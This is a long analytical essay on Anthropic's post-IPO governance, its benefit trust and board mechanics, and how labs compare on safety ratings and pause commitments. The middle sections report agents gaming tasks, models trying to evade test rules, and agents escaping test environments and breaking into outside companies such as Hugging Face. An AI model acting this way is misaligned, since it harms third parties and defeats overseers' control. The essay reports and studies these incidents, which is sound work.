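Before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, used the September charter to work out who had elected each director. In early October the trust's directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. Investors had apparently chosen the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin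 Razavi. If the board split three against three, the charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break the tie. The trust therefore had no working majority for more than four months while Anthropic prepared to go public.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, according to the company's announcement of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026).

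Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government. None of the four built a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body rather than a safety body. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

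Trustees without technical training can still ask good questions, and Bernanke knows more than most people about institutions under stress. But these trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or outside evaluators to judge whether a model needs more testing.

The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

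Harvard's Jesse Fried worries more about guardians doing too much than too little. He told Fortune (2026) that the directors of Ben & Jerry's "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. Anthropic's trustees may be hard to remove too, because they choose their own successors, but they could do much less damage. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can choose directors and give advice.

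### A dispute over two months of tests

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model immediately, the trustees want two more months of testing, and the founders side with the managers.

The trustees would first have to find out about the release. Under the September charter, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary product launch may not require notice, and Frazier found no explicit rule requiring release decisions to go to the board. The trustees would probably hear about a release from the board's safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust.

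The trustees could then ask the managers to delay the release. The managers might well agree, since a public dispute with the trust would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. If they refused, the trustees could not order them to stop, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release in the same situation.

The next step would be a board vote. A Delaware board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so four votes would be enough to impose the delay. The trust's three directors would need the seventh director to join them. None of them has to do what the trustees want, because directors must use their own judgment about what is best for the company and its public benefit. They might reasonably hesitate, since a three-month delay could cost about $18 billion in revenue over a year even at 20% quarterly growth. Rijo also found that Google can tie some of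 its promised financing to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public version of the contract. A director who knew the targets might worry about losing that money as well.

The trustees could replace any of the three who opposed the delay with someone who supported it. If the seventh director opposed it, they would need the nominating committee's consent for a replacement, which Daniela Amodei and her allies could refuse. The trust would then lose the vote four to three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board must go to the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

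The trust could also fail by acting too slowly. Its fourth board seat was still empty about five months after the May resignation, while managers could release a model in an afternoon. Unless the board temporarily blocked the release, customers would be using the model long before a new director took office.

If the seventh director sides with the trust and the board orders the delay, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. If the Class F share counts in that vote, the founders would not need anyone else's votes. But Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, both describe an alliance of founders and employees, which suggests that the employees' votes matter.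 Either way, any one founder could block the dissolution by withholding approval.

Dissolving the trust would be a poor way to win a dispute about two months of testing. A listed company has to send its shareholders formal notice and an explanation before they vote, which usually takes several weeks, and the tests might be finished by then. The threat could still work, because trustees who knew that the founders and staff were united against them might give way early, or choose directors who would never start such a dispute.

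A staff revolt would be faster than a shareholder vote, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 after it dismissed Sam Altman. But employees are less likely to revolt over a short delay than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, so the trustees would be wise to leave Dario Amodei in his job.

The trustees' last resort would be to speak out. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. Criticism published months later would come too late to stop the release, but customers, regulators and the company's own researchers would read it. Privately warning the managers that it was coming might influence them more than three votes on the board.

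If instead the managers wanted the tests and outside investors wanted the release, the investors could sell their shares, complain or bring a lawsuit that they would probably lose. They couldn't replace any directors. Anthropic's structure therefore protects careful founders from less careful shareholders, but it does much less to restrain founders who are in a hurry.

### Employees with $232 billion of stock

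Tallarita's main worry is that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a fight about safety. He also expects the share price to fall when a safety decision hurts profits, which would give investors a reason to pressure the company. Investors don't need votes for that pressure to work, because employees own so much of the stock.

NPR put the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That is about $44 million each on average, or roughly $17 million if the total includes the founders, whose stakes are worth more than $20 billion apiece. Holdings surely differ widely between early and recent recruits. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so they kept at least 90% in Anthropic stock. At $44 million each, a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee about $4 million.

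Many employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and someone who already has $40 million might care less about making another $4 million. People with that much money can also afford to resign on principle. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the opposite effect, telling NPR that having so many multimillionaires on the staff would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". There is little evidence either way, since the shares have traded for only a few weeks. The founders' pledged donations will also be larger if the share price rises, so even a founder with no interest in personal wealth has a reason to care about the price.

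Kreps's second criticism is that public benefit, unlike profit, is hard to measure. This would apply even if nobody at Anthropic cared about money. She told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure that. She thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

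Anthropic's public benefit report gives her argument some support. An annual public report goes well beyond what Delaware requires, but Anthropic chose the five goals it measures itself against. One is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and others concern prosperity and sharing AI's benefits widely. The report also describes Claude helping teams respond to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the dispute over testing, the managers could cite such work to argue that a two-month delay would harm the public too. They might be right, and the company's stated purpose includes no guidance for directors on how to weigh an Ebola response against a small chance of catastrophe.

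### What protects the mission

On the day of the listing, Amodei answered critics by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He said: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." His refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that he will give up some revenue, but the promise would be hard to enforce. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, Amodei's promise may cover a few weeks of testing but not a long halt while competitors continue.

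The founders' voting power is a firmer protection. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the special stock was meant to help insulate Amodei and his co-founders from outside shareholders. It does this well, and public investors have rarely punished such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes probably didn't cause the difference, since the most sought-after companies can demand terms that weaker ones can't. Anthropic can demand such terms too.

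Anthropic sold its shares for more than it first asked, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The founders therefore have no pressing financial reason to give up the structure. That could change if growth stalled and the company needed to raise money again.

PBC status also helps against a takeover, because a PBC's directors don't have to sell to the highest bidder. Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the board's advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would also have to win over the founders, who together can outvote everyone else.

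The listing has already made the structure less secret. On 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, described the trust as opaque, with enormous influence and undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. Outsiders had been asking for the trust's rules for years. Gadinis expects more disclosure to follow, partly because securities law requires it and partly because companies want investors to trust them. He thinks such disclosure could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's charter.

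He may be right, because disclosure gives the trust's directors new leverage. Under US securities rules, a listed company must report within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies. A director who lost the vote on testing could therefore make the dispute public within a week by resigning. The rule doesn't cover trustees, who sit outside the company. Disclosure can also work against the mission, since quarterly accounts will show investors how much a delay reduced sales but not the accident it prevented.

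### Veeva, Lemonade and Warby Parker

Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) are publicly traded, and those that are offer limited guidance for Anthropic. Ortutay names the drug-industry software maker Veeva Systems, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker. Weinberg and Pau value Veeva, the largest listed PBC apart from Anthropic, at about $40 billion. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, nearly forty times as much.

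Veeva is the most encouraging case. It went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, and in 2021 its shareholders approved its conversion to a public benefit corporation. Investors in a successful listed company accepted a duty that, according to Ortutay, shareholders generally dislike because it gives the board more power. However, the change required little of them, because Veeva's stated purpose is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which is close to what it would do anyway.

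Lemonade and Warby Parker give up some money for their missions, but in ways that help them sell. Lemonade donates part of its unused premiums to charities that its customers choose, and Warby Parker distributes a pair of glasses for every pair it sells. Both can set the cost in advance and advertise what they give. Neither has to decide whether to hold back its main product for months while competitors sell theirs. None of the three companies has an outside trust that elects most of its directors. Their survival on the stock market suggests that investors will tolerate a public purpose when it costs little, but Kreps is worried about missions that cost more.

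The most important parts of Anthropic's structure therefore have no real precedent. No court has publicly interpreted the trust agreement. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director, the nominating committee rejecting their choice for the seventh seat, or a deadlock among the founders giving public shareholders control of the general vote. The trustees have never publicly opposed a release that the founders wanted, though they may have changed the managers' minds in private.

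## Do mission-driven labs have better safety practices than ordinary companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI get better safety ratings than ordinary companies, both for their policies and for how their models behave. Their legal structures probably explain only a modest part of the difference. Google DeepMind has no mission structure and scores close to OpenAI on the broadest rating, while the other ordinary companies score far below all three.

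### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

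Seven outside reviewers (six academics and the founder of a youth advocacy group) graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Mission structure | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
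|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.65 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No |

The two mission-driven labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47 (roughly a C+), and the other seven companies average 0.93 (roughly a D−). But Google DeepMind, an ordinary company, is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI, which is 0.38 points behind Anthropic. If legal structure were the main cause of the gap, Google DeepMind should be near the bottom with the other ordinary companies. It has the same letter grade as OpenAI in three of the six domains and is one step behind in the other three (a C against a C+ for safety frameworks, for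 example).

Meta and xAI also show how much a company's practices can change without a mission structure. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about six months. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework and more testing, and it now pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Over the same period xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A founder controls the votes at each parent company, so the difference probably comes from choices by the founders and their managers.

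Even the leaders' grades are mediocre. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade any company received in that domain. For the flagship models the reviewers examined, no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Hardly any had let a truly independent outsider check their safety evaluations, and the top four had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

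Reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. But he said the use had not crossed the red lines Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, because a human had made the final decision. A lab can therefore be involved in serious harm even if it keeps to its stated limits.

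### Does the method favour the mission-driven labs?

One of the 37 indicators is company structure. Reviewers looked at whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so a mission-driven lab gets some credit for its structure. Using the scores as evidence that mission structures improve safety would therefore be circular.

The structure indicator has little effect on the scores. It belongs to the governance domain, and the domain letter grades allow a rough recalculation without that domain. Using all six letter grades, the two labs average 2.33 and the other seven companies 0.72, slightly below the published figures because the letters are rounded. Excluding governance reduces the gap from 1.60 to 1.53, and also excluding information sharing, where companies earn credit for openness, reduces it to 1.46.

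But disclosure affects every domain, because reviewers can grade only what they can see. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just doesn't disclose it. DeepSeek, for example, might test its models carefully without publishing the results. A company that wants the public to trust its mission has an extra reason to publish, so the Index probably overstates how much more safety work the mission-driven labs do.

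The survey raises the same problem. The five companies that answered it took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence and is itself an indicator. The three ordinary companies that answered average 1.40, so the gap between them and the two labs is 1.07 points instead of 1.54.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute also campaigns on AI risk and that several reviewers share its fears. This probably lowers every company's grades. Several reviewers accused even the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, of racing toward AI that can improve itself.

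Still, some indicators favor companies whose leaders share the institute's views. A company can gain credit if its leaders warn the public about extreme risks, or if it endorses a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Mistral's leaders consistently play down such risks, so the company was bound to do badly on these indicators. Whether this scoring is unfair depends on whether the risks are real.

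Mistral, by contrast, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models like its own. Customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy these models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everybody, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on their power.

The objection has some merit. Developers score higher on one indicator if they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. A hospital that adds its own filters to Mistral's model may also have a safer system than tests of the model alone suggest.

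But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's low score. A company that releases open models can still test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework. Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer can't recall it. Mistral promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a framework and has not done so. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high.

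### Safety frameworks compared

A second assessment covers only companies' written promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

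Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. Three smaller developers scored between 8% and 11%. The two mission-driven labs average about 34%, about twice the other ten companies' average of 16%.

The top of the ranking is unchanged, but Google DeepMind drops from a close third to fifth, just behind Meta. The researchers explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments to work out how its models could cause a catastrophe and to monitor them after release. Google's framework relies more on discretionary wording. Google does more safety research than Meta, but this assessment doesn't count research.

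The two labs' lead over Google and Meta is largest in risk governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, against 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. If mission structures affect safety practices, the effect is likely to appear in governance, because the founders of these labs had already had to decide who could overrule whom. But G42, which has no mission structure, scored 38%. SaferAI had helped write its framework, so an ordinary company can evidently get much of the same credit by taking expert advice.

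This assessment gives the Index less independent support than it seems to, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Index's frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Stelling and colleagues also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. One reviewer for the Index thought the replacement had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

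A written promise also helps only if the company keeps it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking ability, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them.

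### How the models behave

A third kind of comparison tests the models instead of reviewing policies. Artificial Analysis launched its own Safety Index on 1 December 2026, and its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains how the index works. The index combines five sets of tests that measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. One set uses common tricks to disguise harmful requests. The overall score gives refusals more weight than helpful answers.

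The company began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as helping to make weapons or abuse children, and left out bias, manipulation and privacy. It tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker would do the same. Leaving out the filters is reasonable if the aim is to measure the danger to the public rather than to a careful business customer, though Mistral could repeat its objection here.

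A high score on such tests shows that a developer can train a model to refuse and can build good filters. It doesn't show whether the developer would delay a profitable model that turned out to be dangerous. Refusal tests can therefore confirm the Future of Life Institute's view of current harms, but not its grades for governance or existential safety.

The same two labs scored highest in earlier refusal tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives results from a Stanford University test based on government regulations and companies' own rules. OpenAI scored 0.93 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.90. Alibaba came third with 0.79, ahead of Google DeepMind (0.74) and Meta (0.71), even though its overall score on the AI Safety Index is less than half Google's. xAI came last with 0.40.

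The size of the gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports results from a second Stanford test, on which every company scored between 0.84 and 0.98. Four of the test's five parts were so easy that no model scored below 0.92, and Google had the top score on two. Nearly all of the difference between companies came from the remaining part, HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which OpenAI scored 0.98, Anthropic 0.92, Meta 0.66, Google 0.65 and xAI 0.40.

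EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* also reports small differences, on an index based partly on the EU AI Act's requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76 out of 100, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V3.2 both scored 73, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 71. These scores alone give little reason to care which kind of company leads.

The companies differ more clearly in how well their models' safeguards withstand attacks. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The group also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses. Google and SpaceX could therefore catch up by copying their competitors' defences.

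The newest results are about cheating by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent cheats when it uses a loophole to get a good result without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites Anthropic research that found models that learn to cheat in training can go on to misbehave more seriously.

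The table shows how the five companies that appear in most of these comparisons did.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Stelling and colleagues, written frameworks | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| HELM AIR, harder refusal test | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| HELM Safety, easier test | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
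| Gray Swan, agents that cheat (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% to 62.8% | – | 50.9% |

Of the three Google models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates differ from each other far more than Google's lowest rate differs from Claude's, even though all three models came from the same company with the same legal structure. How a developer trains a model evidently has a large effect on how often it cheats.

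Customers also want agents that do the work they claim to have done, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic may be ahead on this test mainly because they are better at training agents. OpenAI did better than Anthropic on it and on both Stanford tests, although Anthropic has the higher governance grade.

The low cheating rates may not carry over to harder tasks either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The test included no models from ordinary companies, so we can't tell from it whether those models would have cheated more.

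### Break-ins during security tests

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened at mission-driven labs. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from another safety group spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

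Claude models also entered real outside systems several times during Anthropic's tests. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British government evaluation in August found that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online. The evaluators had not told the models to stay off the internet. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the evaluators were also unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

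Ordinary companies had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express described Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Agents got out of their test environments at labs overseen by a trust or a foundation, and also at Google, despite its size and experience.

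Counting the incidents would be a poor way to compare the companies. A more capable model is more likely to escape containment, and a company that runs more security tests gives its models more chances to do so. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will also look worse than one that doesn't. The incidents do show that good scores on refusal tests offer little assurance about how agents will behave when they work for several days.

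The labs' responses are more informative. On 18 August, OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先*, Anthropic announced a pause in its riskiest training environments about two weeks later. OpenAI also delayed part of the development and release of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the incidents, Anthropic planned to have METR independently review its own cases.

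These pauses are some of the best evidence that the two labs will accept a commercial cost for safety, since they were competing with each other for first place. But the head of a French AI safety centre, whom 吕 quotes, thought the incidents had probably left Anthropic little choice. An ordinary company whose agents had broken into other people's computers would also have good reasons to stop and fix the problem, including lawsuits and frightened customers. A pause before any incident would have been much stronger evidence that the mission made a difference.

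### How much of the difference comes from the mission?

Company size explains little of the difference in safety practices. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba could all easily afford safety teams as good as Anthropic's, but they scored 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87 on the AI Safety Index. Money may matter more for small developers such as Mistral, which would have to move researchers off model building to run a large testing programme.

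National law explains part of the gap with China. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 on the Index, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than voluntary safety work. The three ordinary American companies average 1.33. But xAI scored a quarter as much as Anthropic under the same American laws. Mistral came last, though it is based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law of any large market.

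Founders and researchers probably explain more of the difference. People who took the dangers of AGI seriously founded all three top-scoring developers. Reviewers ranked these companies highest on existential safety because the companies had done more research on it and supported more outside researchers. But concern alone isn't enough, because founders also have to hire safety researchers, give them compute and listen to them. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he worried about who would control AGI, yet the AI company he started later came seventh.

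The best available estimate of how much of the safety gap is due to the mission structure comes from comparing the two labs with Google DeepMind, which resembles them in origins, talent and technical ability but belongs to an ordinary company. The two labs average 2.47 on the Index, and the other six ordinary companies average 0.75. Google scores 2.01, which is nearly three-quarters of the way from the companies' average to the labs'. If Google differs from the labs only in its structure, structure accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

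This is a rough estimate from a single company, and it could be wrong in either direction. Google may have adopted some of its practices because Anthropic and OpenAI did so first, in which case the mission-driven labs have done more good than their lead over Google suggests. But Anthropic accounts for most of that lead, and its founders might have run an ordinary company just as carefully. The estimate also depends on the measure. On the harder Stanford test, Google is only about halfway between the other ordinary companies and the two labs, so either the mission or better engineering could explain more of the difference.

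The effect of a lab's mission is also hard to separate from the effect of its founders, because mission structures are created by founders who care about safety. The structure may matter most after those founders leave. Meta and xAI swapped places on the Index in half a year without any vote or legal filing, and Google could improve or decline just as fast under a new chief executive. A trust or foundation that chose the directors could at least object to a decline, though neither has yet had to do so in public.

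Which ordinary company takes the lead may therefore matter more for safety than whether one does. Google's score is 0.46 points below the mission-driven labs' average, and xAI's is 1.36 points below Google's, a gap about three times as large.

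## Do rivals without a safety mission weaken everyone's commitments?

A company can make AI less safe without taking the lead. If xAI or Google comes close enough, Anthropic and OpenAI may drop precautions to stay in front. The evidence partly supports this concern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all promised to stop work on a model they can't make safe, but these promises, their most demanding, depend at least partly on what competitors do. Less demanding safeguards have survived, and some have spread between companies.

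### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

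A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the follower has two options:

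- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − *D*.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore hold its safety at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

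| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can hold | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the first row tried to hold its safety at 0.7, the follower could expect 0.28 from letting it win and 0.4 from undercutting it, so the leader has to give up precautions it would rather keep.

The enmity in this calculation is the follower's. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e* for simplicity, but the derivation doesn't need that assumption. A leader with excellent motives still has to cut safety if the team behind it hates losing. Ordinary companies therefore matter even while a mission-driven lab leads, because a company that earns nothing when a competitor wins has an enmity close to 1. The leader's motives matter too, because a leader that doubts the danger may not be careful even when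 its lead is large enough to allow it.

Shared ownership reduces enmity. Google and Microsoft both own part of Anthropic, so they would profit if it won. In this model, such stakes make the race safer, though critics usually treat them as a threat to the labs' independence. Elon Musk, who spent years suing OpenAI, is a harder case. The model doesn't cover teams that would prefer a disaster to a competitor's success, though the paper mentions that they could exist.

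More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and teams know each other's capabilities, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk rises because the top two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, since the chance with two teams falls to 50% if neither knows its own capability or the other's. On this view, public rankings of AI models do some harm because they show a trailing team how much safety it would have to give up to win.

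In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that binds itself to total safety lowers the risk of disaster when the race is close, but raises it when the leader already has room to be careful. They don't work out this consequence of their formula, but it matters for labs that say they cannot pause alone. If the leader in the table's first row bound itself to total safety, whatever happened, the follower would win with its safety just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 30%. The follower also wants to avoid a disaster, so it cuts safety only as much as it must to win. With a lead of 0.5, an unbound leader could hold its safety at 0.83, but if it bound itself to total safety, the follower would win with its safety at 0.5.

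The paper acknowledges that teams could differ in enmity, have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, or adjust their safety gradually, and that its model simplifies these away. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, raised two larger omissions. A government regulator could stop teams from undercutting each other, and some kinds of safety are necessary for a product to work, so precautions don't always slow a team down. Real companies also can't see exactly how careful their competitors are, and they race many times instead of once.

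The model's most important omission may be disagreement about the danger. Its teams all know the true chance of disaster and fear it equally. But Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks, and a company that thinks precautions are pointless will skip them even without competition. The formula is useful for showing the direction of each effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### How four companies changed their pause commitments

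A pause commitment is a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the developer can't contain specified dangers. Anthropic made one in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

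Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, and each depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
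- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the February text, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic has since revised this threshold.

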